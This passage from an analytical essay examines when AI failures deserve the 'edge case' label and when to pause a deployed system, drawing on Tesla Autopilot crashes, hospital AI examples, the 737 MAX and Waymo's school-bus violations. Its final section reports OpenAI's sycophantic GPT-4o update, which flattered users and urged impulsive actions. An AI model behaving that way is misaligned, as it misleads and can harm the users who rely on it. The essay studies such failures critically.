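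Koopman's slides put a question mark beside the claim that real roads are like this. Developers can check their own records to see whether most serious errors fall into a few recurring kinds, in which case fixing them one by one should work. But if nearly every error is of a new kind, calling each one an edge case hides how many errors there are.

In that second situation, fixing more individual faults won't be enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) recommends using observed events to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, and building systems that stay safe in situations nobody foresaw. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, considers solving every edge case impractical and turns to people who help cars remotely. These remote assistants can also make mistakes. Koopman reports that one triggered an event on 12 January 2026 in which a robotaxi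 in Austin illegally passed a stopped school bus.

### Whether the description is too narrow

An organisation can make any event look rare by describing it in enough detail. If a description has five independent details and each is true of one case in ten, only one case in 100,000 fits it. But if one of those details was enough to make the model fail, the fault affects one case in ten.

Reviewers therefore need to find the failure class, the set of situations in which the same weakness would produce the same kind of error. Replaying the event with one detail changed at a time shows which details matter. In the hospital case, a full description might mention the patient's age, the size of the tumour and the new machine, but the error depended on the contrast setting, which every scan from that machine shares.

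The reviewers then search logs, complaints and reports from other customers for more cases in the same class, including near misses in which a person corrected the error in time.

A class can also be too broad. Any two car crashes have something in common, but a category such as "perception failures" is too general to identify what needs repair. A class is useful when a single mechanism explains its errors and a single remedy could plausibly prevent them. For example, when Waymo called its cars' entries into closed freeway lanes largely isolated, whether the events shared a cause mattered more than how many there were.

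### Why organisations accept the label too easily

People can mislabel an event without intending to deceive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Those flights returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on launches before Columbia was lost in 2003, and NASA had come to accept that too.

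In a review, normalisation shows up as a limit that moves after each breach, or as the same anomaly closed several times with a note that nothing serious happened. Reviewers can find it by listing every past exception in date order, next to the limit that applied at the time. Moving a limit is sometimes reasonable, but the reason should be that engineers understand the mechanism better rather than that they have had a run of good luck.

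Richard Cook and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, described another barrier, which they called "distancing through differencing". They examined a chemical fire during maintenance at a high-technology factory. People who reviewed the fire focused on real and imagined differences between its circumstances and their own, which let them regard it as somebody else's problem. A hospital might dismiss another hospital's missed diagnosis because that hospital has a different scanner, an older version of the model and less experienced staff.

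A list of differences with no evidence that any of them affects the error is a sign of distancing. Reviewers should ask whether each difference would have prevented the failure. If the contrast setting caused the error and the other hospital's scanner uses the same setting, a different brand name is irrelevant. Some differences do matter, so reviewers can reasonably start an investigation with the list, but the list alone doesn't justify skipping the investigation.

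An organisation can also blame the user. After a Tesla driver died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, the company said that the crash could have happened only if he was not paying attention to the road. Its statement, quoted in Fortune's *Tesla Blames Driver in Latest Fatal Model X Crash* (2018), said that his family had reported that he knew the system was unreliable in that exact location. Tesla offered this as evidence against him, but if the system had repeatedly gone wrong there, it is also evidence of a recurring fault. The NTSB listed driver distraction among the safety issues in the crash, but also driver monitoring, the system's operating scope and insufficient federal oversight.

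An organisation may be too quick to blame the user if its reviewers cite the manual without checking how many other users ignore it, or if they recommend only reminders. Usage records can help show whether the blame is fair. It may be fair if one user in a million misuses the system in a certain way, but if a tenth of users do, the developer should have designed for it.

### Tesla and the crossing trucks

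Two fatal crashes in Florida, nearly three years apart, show how these problems can combine. Both drivers were using Autopilot, a Tesla system that steers within a lane and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In each case a truck crossed the highway, the car drove under its trailer without braking, and the impact sheared off the roof. The table uses figures from two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020).

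| | Williston, 7 May 2016 | Delray Beach, 1 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Model S at 74 mph, limit 65 | Model 3 at 69 mph, limit 55 |
| Light | Afternoon | Just before dawn |
| Truck | Turning left across the highway | Crossing from a farm driveway |
| Autopilot in use | 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip | The last 9.9 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in those 37 minutes | Not detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
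| Collision warning or automatic braking | Neither | Neither |

In a June 2016 statement reprinted by WRAL TechWire, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. It also mentioned the trailer's height and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact". That phrase referred only to how the car passed under the trailer, but anyone reading the full list of details would think such an accident was unlikely to recur.

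Tesla added that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles with Autopilot on, while the United States had one road death per 94 million miles. The Poisson interval for Autopilot's death rate runs from one in 23 million miles to one in 5.1 billion, so the data could not show whether Autopilot was safer or more dangerous than average. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles (Updates)* (2016) included the same objection at the time, that one event was not enough for a meaningful comparison.

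Deaths per mile are also a poor measure of this failure. Most drivers brake for a crossing truck, so the car's failure to react usually doesn't add to the death count. To estimate the failure rate, Tesla would have needed to know how often Autopilot encountered crossing vehicles and how often it responded. The NTSB listed the lack of good safety metrics and exposure data for automated vehicles among the issues in the Williston case.

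The weakness had also been foreseen. According to NHTSA, the car's camera system was trained to recognise vehicles from a large set of images of their rears, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The car braked automatically only if both systems identified a target. Trucks routinely cross highways that have side roads, but the side of a truck was outside the training distribution, mainly because the developers had built the system to prevent rear-end collisions.

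The best evidence in Tesla's favour is that NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. None of the dozen carmakers the agency surveyed had designed automatic braking to handle crossing vehicles, and a Mercedes it tested failed to respond effectively in the same situations. Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive, and in both crashes the truck driver had failed to give way.

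Eight months later, the NTSB agreed that the system had not been designed to detect a crossing truck but reached a more critical conclusion. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Autopilot had "worked as designed", but that it was designed for limited tasks in a limited range of environments (Claims Journal, *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash*, 2017). According to the car's manual, automatic steering was for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles join and leave by ramps. But the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings, and at up to 90 mph on the highway where the driver died.

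NHTSA had asked whether the product did what its maker intended, while the NTSB asked how to prevent another death. An organisation can repeat NHTSA's mistake in its own review if it stops at the finding that the system "worked as designed". Engineers could have kept Autopilot off roads where trucks cross, even if they could not yet make the car brake reliably for crossing trucks. The NTSB noted that the technology could already identify the type of road a car was on. It recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers.

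Tesla had already changed the warnings in September 2016 so that the system alerted drivers sooner after they took their hands off the wheel. Drivers who ignored too many alerts temporarily lost automatic steering. These changes did not stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic.

The later crash at Delray Beach lacked several of the details that had made Williston look unusual. It was dark or nearly dark, so a bright sky cannot explain why the car failed to respond. The road had 34 side roads and private driveways along five miles, and security officers at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left the farm each day. Tesla told the NTSB that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that the camera and radar detections had never matched. The new warnings did not help because the driver had engaged automatic steering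 less than ten seconds before impact, and at 69 mph the first alert would have come after about 25 seconds.

Tesla emphasised the driver's behaviour, saying that he had "immediately removed his hands from the wheel" after switching Autopilot on (Claims Journal, 2019). According to CNN (2019), the company also said that customers had driven more than a billion miles with the system, and that drivers who used it properly and stayed attentive were safer than those without it. Both statements could be true without addressing this class of failure, because a safety figure for attentive drivers cannot show what happens when drivers stop paying attention. The NTSB had already warned that people are poor at monitoring automation.

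Tesla also told the NTSB that limits on operating scope did not apply to driver-assistance systems, because the driver decides where to use them. It considered Autopilot safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained ready to take control. This position is coherent, but it makes the driver the only safeguard against a known weakness. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it found was probably due to overreliance on the automation. It also listed two contributing factors on Tesla's side: a design that let the driver disengage from driving, and the failure to limit where the system could run.

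The NTSB also criticised NHTSA, which had responded to an earlier recommendation by saying it had no plans to develop a method for checking such limits. Six carmakers had received the NTSB's recommendations after Williston, and only Tesla had not officially responded.

No one can know whether a restriction would have saved the second driver, since he might have been distracted even without Autopilot, and the truck would still have pulled out. The edge-case label is still wrong, because the system's difficulty with crossing trucks was already known, the situation was common on that road, and the car maker had a partial remedy that did not require solving the perception problem.

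NHTSA later examined a much wider class of crashes in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489 because they were unrelated, lacked data, did not involve Autopilot or were another driver's fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. According to a copy of the detailed analysis, NHTSA grouped these crashes by a shared mechanism: a disengaged driver meets something that Autopilot cannot handle, such as a crossing truck or a parked fire engine.

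By this standard, the two Florida crashes were part of a recurring problem. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role, and concluded that the system's controls were too weak for how much it let drivers do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to strengthen the warnings and reduce confusion about whether the system was on.

Installing a remedy does not show that it works. According to Fortune (2024), one new function slowed the car more noticeably when Autopilot switched off, but drivers had to turn that function on themselves. Koopman told the magazine he doubted Tesla had done much analysis to prove that the changes would improve safety. NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the changes were effective. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly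 Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not measure how many crashes the update prevented.

### When the label is justified

An organisation can reasonably call an event an edge case if it meets all of these conditions:

- Reviewers have defined the failure class by its cause, and have searched for other members, including errors that people caught in time.
- The harm would be tolerable even at the upper end of the interval for the recurrence rate, given how much the organisation expects to use the system.
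- The organisation's records of unusual situations do not suggest a large number of other rare failures that together make a common one.
- Restricting the system's operating scope or adding a safeguard would do more harm than leaving the fault, and the organisation has evidence for this.
- Someone with no stake in avoiding the repair has checked the reasoning, and a further event of the same class automatically reopens the case.

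A calculation alone cannot settle the second condition, because a company may tolerate a risk that its customers or bystanders would reject. The company should write down what level of harm it accepted and who agreed to it.

The hospital's missed scan does not meet these conditions. The contrast setting affects every image from the new machine, radiologists found eight more misses, and the hospital can send those scans to a person. The answer could differ if the model had failed because the patient's organs were mirrored from left to right. If this is true of one patient in 10,000 and the model reads everyone else correctly, the network would see about 73 such patients in its 730,000 scans a year. Retraining the model for so few people might not be worth the risk of new errors, and "edge case" would be a fair description. The network should still mark those patients' records and have a radiologist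 read their scans.

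## Deciding whether to pause while the cause is unknown

On the first day, the hospital network knows of one missed condition in 3,000 scans from the new machine. It has not yet re-read the other scans, and nobody has tested the contrast setting. It still has to decide whether patients are likely to suffer more harm if the model keeps running or if radiologists do its work. Suppose the review will take 14 days.

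### Comparing the two harms

The expected harm from keeping the system running is

$$r \times u \times h \times d,$$

where $r$ is the recurrence rate per use, $u$ the number of uses per day, $h$ the average harm per failure and $d$ the length of the review in days. If one missed condition counts as one unit of harm, the new scanner gives

$$\frac{1}{3{,}000}\times 100\times 1\times 14\approx 0.47.$$

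The network should therefore expect about half a miss during the review, which means a 37% chance of at least one.

A pause does harm too, because the fallback has to do the work. Let $b$ be the extra harm the fallback does per use, compared with the system when it is free of this fault. Only the extra counts, since radiologists and the model both miss some patients in ordinary work. Over the same days it comes to

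$$b \times u \times d.$$

Suppose the extra reading tires the radiologists and delays some results, doing as much harm as one missed condition per 10,000 scans. Over 1,400 scans, that harm equals 0.14 missed conditions. This is less than 0.47, so the network should send the new scanner's images to radiologists.

The number of uses and the number of days appear in both formulas and cancel out. In its simplest form, the rule is to pause if

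$$r\times h > b.$$

The length of the review therefore affects the decision only if conditions change during it. Radiologists may cope without the system for a week and then fall behind, which raises $b$. A company may add cars to its fleet during the review, which raises the harm from continuing if a pause would also have stopped the expansion.

### Pausing 100 scans or all 2,000

The network could also take the model off every scanner. It knows of one miss in 30 days, so it should expect 14/30, or about 0.47, misses in another 14 days, whether the fault lies in the new scanner's images or affects the whole model. Pausing everything can't avoid more than that, but it gives the radiologists 20 times as many extra scans as pausing the model on the new scanner alone.

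The table compares the two pauses for different values of $b$. A pause is better than carrying on if its extra harm is below 0.47.

| Extra harm from radiologists, per scan | Pausing 100 scans a day | Pausing 2,000 scans a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.014: pause | 0.28: pause |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14: pause | 2.8: keep running |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4: keep running | 28: keep running |

The narrow pause stops being the better choice when the radiologists do extra harm in one in 3,000 scans, and the full pause when they do so in one in 60,000. The difference between the two pauses is probably larger in practice, because a department that can absorb 100 more scans a day may be overwhelmed by 2,000.

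The narrow pause avoids the full 0.47 misses only if the new scanner is the cause. If the fault affects all scanners equally, diverting 5% of the scans avoids only 5% of the misses, or 0.023. If radiologists do extra harm at a rate of one in 10,000, the narrow pause is worthwhile when there is at least a 26% chance that the scanner is the cause. The chance is probably that high, because the scanner is unfamiliar and the miss happened within its first month.

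At one in 100,000, both pauses are better than carrying on, but the full pause is better than the narrow one only if the chance that the scanner caused the error is below 40%.

### Allowing for uncertainty

With one failure, the Poisson interval runs from about one-fortieth of the natural estimate to 5.57 times that estimate, or 0.012 to 2.6 expected misses over the 14 days. At 2.6 misses, the narrow pause is better even if the radiologists do extra harm at a rate of one in 1,000, but the full pause still does slightly more harm than it prevents if that rate is one in 10,000.

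Neither end of the interval is the right number for an expected harm, which should be an average over the plausible rates. Suppose that, before the error, the network regarded every rate as equally likely. One observed failure makes an expected count of $\lambda$ plausible in proportion to $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, so the average is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda\cdot\lambda e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda}\,d\lambda}=2.$$

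This doubles the estimate from 0.47 to 0.93 misses. Good earlier test results would lower it, but only if the tests included images like those from the new scanner.

Unnoticed failures are a bigger problem. The nine misses that radiologists will later find raise the expected number of misses over 14 days to 4.2. Nobody knows about these nine on the first day, but the network's staff do know that the one miss found so far is probably an undercount.

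The harm per failure is also uncertain. If most failures do no harm but one in a thousand kills somebody, an organisation that has seen 20 harmless failures has learned very little about the average harm.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Because an organisation can lift a pause the next day but can't undo a death caused by keeping the system running, it has reason to give permanent harm more weight. It also has reason to lean towards pausing when the cases for pausing and continuing are close.

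The argument depends on harm from the fallback being easier to undo than harm from the model's errors. For the 100 scans it probably is, since most patients can wait a day longer for a result. If the hospital switched off the model for all 2,000 scans, a patient with a brain haemorrhage might wait too long, and that harm would be permanent too.

Sometimes the organisation can make the failure easier to reverse. The hospital could leave the model running and have a radiologist check every scan from the new machine within two days. The model would miss as many patients as before, but most misses would become short delays. This would take about as much of the radiologists' time as a pause, though they could do the work when the department is quiet.

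### The value of a quick check

The decision made on the first day can be changed during the review. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new scanner causes one miss in every 333 scans and an 80% chance that it causes none. Suppose also that the radiologists cause extra harm in one of every 2,000 scans, and that a check of stored scans can show in three days whether the scanner causes misses.

| Plan | Expected harm over 14 days |
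|---|---|
| Keep the model running throughout | 0.84 |
| Pause throughout | 0.70 |
| Keep it running for three days, then pause only if the check finds a fault | 0.29 |
| Pause for three days, then resume unless the check finds a fault | 0.26 |

The check reduces expected harm far more than the choice between running and pausing does, so the organisation should first find the quickest test that could change its decision and set a date to decide again.

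A pause need not cut off the data needed to find the cause, because the model can keep running silently, producing answers that no clinician sees. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), suggests this as a way to test a model in a new clinical setting. The hospital's radiologists would read the 100 scans a day and compare their findings with the model's. If the true rate is nine misses in 3,000 scans, 14 days of silent running would almost certainly reveal at least one miss. A driverless car is harder to test this way, because its movements affect what other road users do.

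### The case for pausing

The error exposed a situation that the tests did not cover, although the organisation had believed that they covered the system's work. It doesn't know how many other such situations there are. Any estimate of $r$ comes from the same records that gave no sign of the first error, so it's odd to rely on them to show that a second is unlikely.

The organisation also has an interest in continuing. A robotaxi company loses fares as soon as it stops its cars, while pedestrians bear much of the risk if it carries on. The company's staff choose the values of $h$ and $b$, and small, defensible choices can all favour continuing. Bystanders usually have no say in the calculation. Requiring the system to stop unless someone independent agrees that it may continue would correct some of this bias.

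One storm or software update can also trigger the fault in many copies of the model on the same day, whereas the fallback's errors are usually spread out and familiar. For example, a hospital whose radiologists read scans for decades without the model has a reasonable idea of how often they misread them.

Finally, a second accident may do far more harm than a pause. The public may forgive one failure, but not a repeat of a failure the company knew about. Even Nidhi Kalra, who wants driverless cars on the road early, warns in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and that this might cause the greatest loss of life over time.

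### The case against pausing

Opponents of pausing reply that stopping the system passes its work to a fallback that carries its own risk. The fallback's failures attract less attention because people are used to them. A driverless car that hits a cyclist makes national news, while most crashes by human drivers do not. An organisation that reacts to the failures it reads about will therefore pause too often, and more people may die.

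Kalra and her colleague David Groves made an early and influential version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research institute RAND that compared two policies for the United States. Under the first, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035. Under the second, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. The study estimated that by 2070 the first policy would save 1.1 million lives and the second 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them and over the near term in most.

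Early introduction does better partly because the cars improve with driving. On this view, a pause causes more deaths now by returning journeys to human drivers, and further deaths later by delaying those improvements.

Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer.

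There is similar evidence in medicine. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. Hospitals that introduce alerts may improve their care in other ways at the same time, so the alerts may not account for the whole difference. But if they account for even part of it, switching off such a system could lead to more deaths.

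A policy of stopping the system after every serious error would discourage people from reporting errors, and a strict enough version would keep the system off permanently.

### How far each argument reaches

The RAND study compares a national policy with a 20-year delay, so it is little help in judging a two-week pause. It also assumes that the cars are already safer than the average driver, and a new failure of unknown size is a reason to check that assumption. Kalra thought the right answer was probably somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for near perfection. RAND discloses that her husband co-founded a driverless-car company and says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the study.

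Waymo's comparison, like Tesla's deaths per mile, is an average that can hide a particular failure. For example, it does not count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The result also depends on which human drivers, roads and types of crash it includes. Kalra pointed out in 2017 that there was no accepted method for deciding whether a car is safer than a human driver.

The size of the average benefit matters too. In late 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If human drivers had taken over all those miles for two weeks, we would expect about 0.04 deaths, at the rate of one per 94 million miles that Tesla quoted for the United States in 2016. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so the total harm would be greater. Even so, the benefit over two weeks is small, and a short pause in one city or at certain hours would give up only a small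 part of it.

The case for pausing is therefore strongest when the organisation can isolate the suspect inputs and has a good fallback for them, and weakest when the pause would be broad or long, or the fallback is weak. In the scanner example, the arguments for and against pausing both support diverting the 100 scans and leaving the model running on the rest while radiologists re-read the stored images. Disagreements are harder to resolve when nobody can estimate how much harm the next failure would do, as three real decisions show.

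### The sepsis model in Michigan

In April 2020, the committee that oversees clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital decided to stop the hospital's sepsis alerts. In a letter, Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, attribute the problem to dataset shift. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A patient with a fever was now more likely to have COVID-19, so the model raised false alarms.

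Later evidence supports the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts but leaves the cause less certain. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, daily alerts across the 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, which means about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

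The committee could act without settling this, because even accurate alerts do little good if the staff can't respond to them. The harm from each alert is small, but the model was producing them all day.

The harm from the pause depended on how many cases only the model would have caught. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, in which the algorithm rarely found sepsis that staff had not already flagged. If that was still true in 2020, staff were a good fallback and the pause did little harm. The lower death rates in other studies are weak evidence against this, since they come from emergency departments using many different alert systems, whereas Michigan's nurses handled alerts about patients already admitted.

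The hospital could have tried something narrower than a pause, such as raising the score that triggered an alert. That would have reduced the number of alerts, but the model, which already missed most cases, would have missed more. The pause was a sound decision on the available evidence, although nobody has shown that it improved patients' health. The University of Michigan also notes that the 24-hospital study did not measure how much the alerts had worn the staff down.

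### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faced a much graver decision when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and it had to consider whether to ground the aircraft. The fault was in MCAS, flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Engineers had written its rules by hand rather than training it on data, so the crash was not an out-of-distribution error in the sense used here. But the case is a rare example of a regulator that quantified such a decision and left a record of the figures.

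MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On the Indonesian flight, a faulty sensor reported too steep an angle, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the FAA projected that even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over its 30-year life unless Boeing fixed MCAS. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft only after this second crash.

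The projection of 15 crashes covers 30 years and an estimated 4,800 aircraft, but the decision in December concerned only the seven months until the fix. Fifteen crashes in 144,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have had about 0.02 expected crashes in seven months, or between four and five expected deaths. This rough figure is probably too low, because the fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800.

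Those deaths would still outweigh the direct danger of grounding the aircraft, since airlines could have used other aircraft with good safety records or cancelled flights. Grounding would also have been very expensive and would have disrupted travel. A regulator that gave heavy weight to the expense and disruption might have kept the aircraft flying on the FAA's own numbers, so the quality of the decision depended on how accurate those numbers were.

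The most important one was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance expects pilots to recognise and react to this kind of problem in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. If one pilot in four had failed to react, the same calculation would have given about 0.6 crashes before July and more than 100 expected deaths.

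A single simulator test can't show whether the right figure was one in 100 or one in four. But the conclusion depended almost entirely on that figure, and the FAA had just seen a real crew fail to recover. The FAA should have calculated how far off the figure could be before the conclusion changed, as the table for the radiologists does. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, so exposure to the unfixed fault grew.

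Steve Dickson, who had since become head of the FAA, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in December 2019. According to Aerospace America, the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause. In later written answers, however, he said that after the first crash the agency knew a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and had already decided Boeing must change the design.

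The full investigation of the Indonesian crash took a year, but the FAA did not need it to know that the same fault could recur on any aircraft whose sensor failed. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, nevertheless called the crash a "one off" in a briefing to members of Congress in February 2019, a month before the second crash.

An expert panel of the National Academies of Sciences later made 13 recommendations for improving the FAA's risk assessments. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* says the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. The agency also declined to tell the House committee which senior officials had known about the analysis, which matters because a risk calculation is of little use unless it reaches the people who can ground the aircraft.

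### Waymo and Austin's school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a bus but then drove on while its stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it and make the car move off.

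Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the behaviour in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send a correction, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The fault first appeared in the August release, so returning to the earlier version might have removed it sooner.

Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. According to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), the district asked for a partial pause, with the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. That is just over eight hours a day, including both rush hours, so Waymo would have lost a good deal of business.

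Waymo refused to pause. The district's police chief said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (CNN, quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Waymo says it believes the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

The recurrence rate was unusually well known. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) gives an average of 1.5 violations a week in Austin up to 20 November. If the update had not reduced that rate, a two-week pause would have prevented about three violations.

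The main uncertainty was the harm per violation. None of the 19 violations hurt anyone, but that is limited evidence of low risk. If 15% of such violations injured a child, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 19. Waymo's better argument was that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, which would make the true injury rate far lower.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that Austin's school hours accounted for one-twentieth of Waymo's driving, or 200,000 miles in two weeks. Human drivers covering that distance would cause about 0.002 deaths at the 2016 national rate. Even if Waymo's cars otherwise killed no one, pausing during those hours to prevent three violations would save lives overall if more than about one violation in 1,400 was fatal. Nobody knows whether the true rate is higher than that.

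Human drivers also pass school buses, so the fallback does harm too. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do so before it decided on a recall on 2 December, but the recall report gives no rates, so outsiders can't check the comparison. A preliminary NTSB account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), provides evidence both for and against pausing. It covers the incident of 12 January 2026 that Koopman attributed to a remote assistant. The empty Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. Five cars with human drivers also passed it. The incident happened at 7:55 a.m., during the hours when the district had wanted Waymo's cars off the road.

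The decision depended mostly on whether the update had worked, and there were already signs that it hadn't fully worked. Axios reports that the district told the regulator NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. But Wilkins cites a report of at least one violation after that date.

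Waymo and the district could have agreed in advance on what evidence would show whether the update worked. If it had changed nothing and violations had continued at 1.5 a week, there would have been about a 5% chance of two weeks without one. Waymo could have kept its cars off the road during school hours for those two weeks while it tested the update with safety drivers around real buses. Or it could have kept operating and promised to stop at the next violation. If Waymo was right about the update, the second plan would not have interrupted its service.

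On 3 December 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had grounded or restricted any cars after each incident, and why. It also asked for the company's procedures for deciding when to ground its fleet (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). A company with written thresholds can answer such a request by showing that it followed them, instead of having to defend a judgement made under pressure to keep running.

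In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had fixed the fault. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and pursues it.

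Waymo had justified staying on the road by saying that the update had solved the problem. The district had good reason to doubt this at the time, and a pause during school hours would have protected children while the company found out whether the update had worked. The later incidents do not prove that a pause would have prevented an injury, and they may have several causes, as the remote assistant's mistake suggests. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that identifying those causes is one of the inquiry's aims.

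## Pauses and rollbacks by developers of general-purpose models

Austin's school district could ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain hours because school buses run on a known schedule. The developer of a general-purpose model can rarely limit a pause in this way. People use these models for homework, software, legal letters and personal advice, and nobody approved them for a fixed list of tasks. They therefore have no operating scope in the usual sense, and a weakness may appear in any conversation.

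ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, a serious error that affects one user in a million each week affects 500 people, and a shutdown takes the service away from everyone. However, the developer usually still has the previous version, so it can often withdraw a faulty update and keep the service running.

The developer can also halt the training or testing of its next model, cut off that model's access to software tools, or stop its own staff from using it. Halting training doesn't protect current users, because the released model stays the same. But a model in training may already be running programs and connecting to other computers, so it can harm outsiders before it is released.

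### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

In its first account, published within days, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail. OpenAI shows the model a prompt, rates its responses using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened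 the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The update had passed several kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Staff talked to the model and judged how it behaved | Some said it felt slightly off, though nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
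| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

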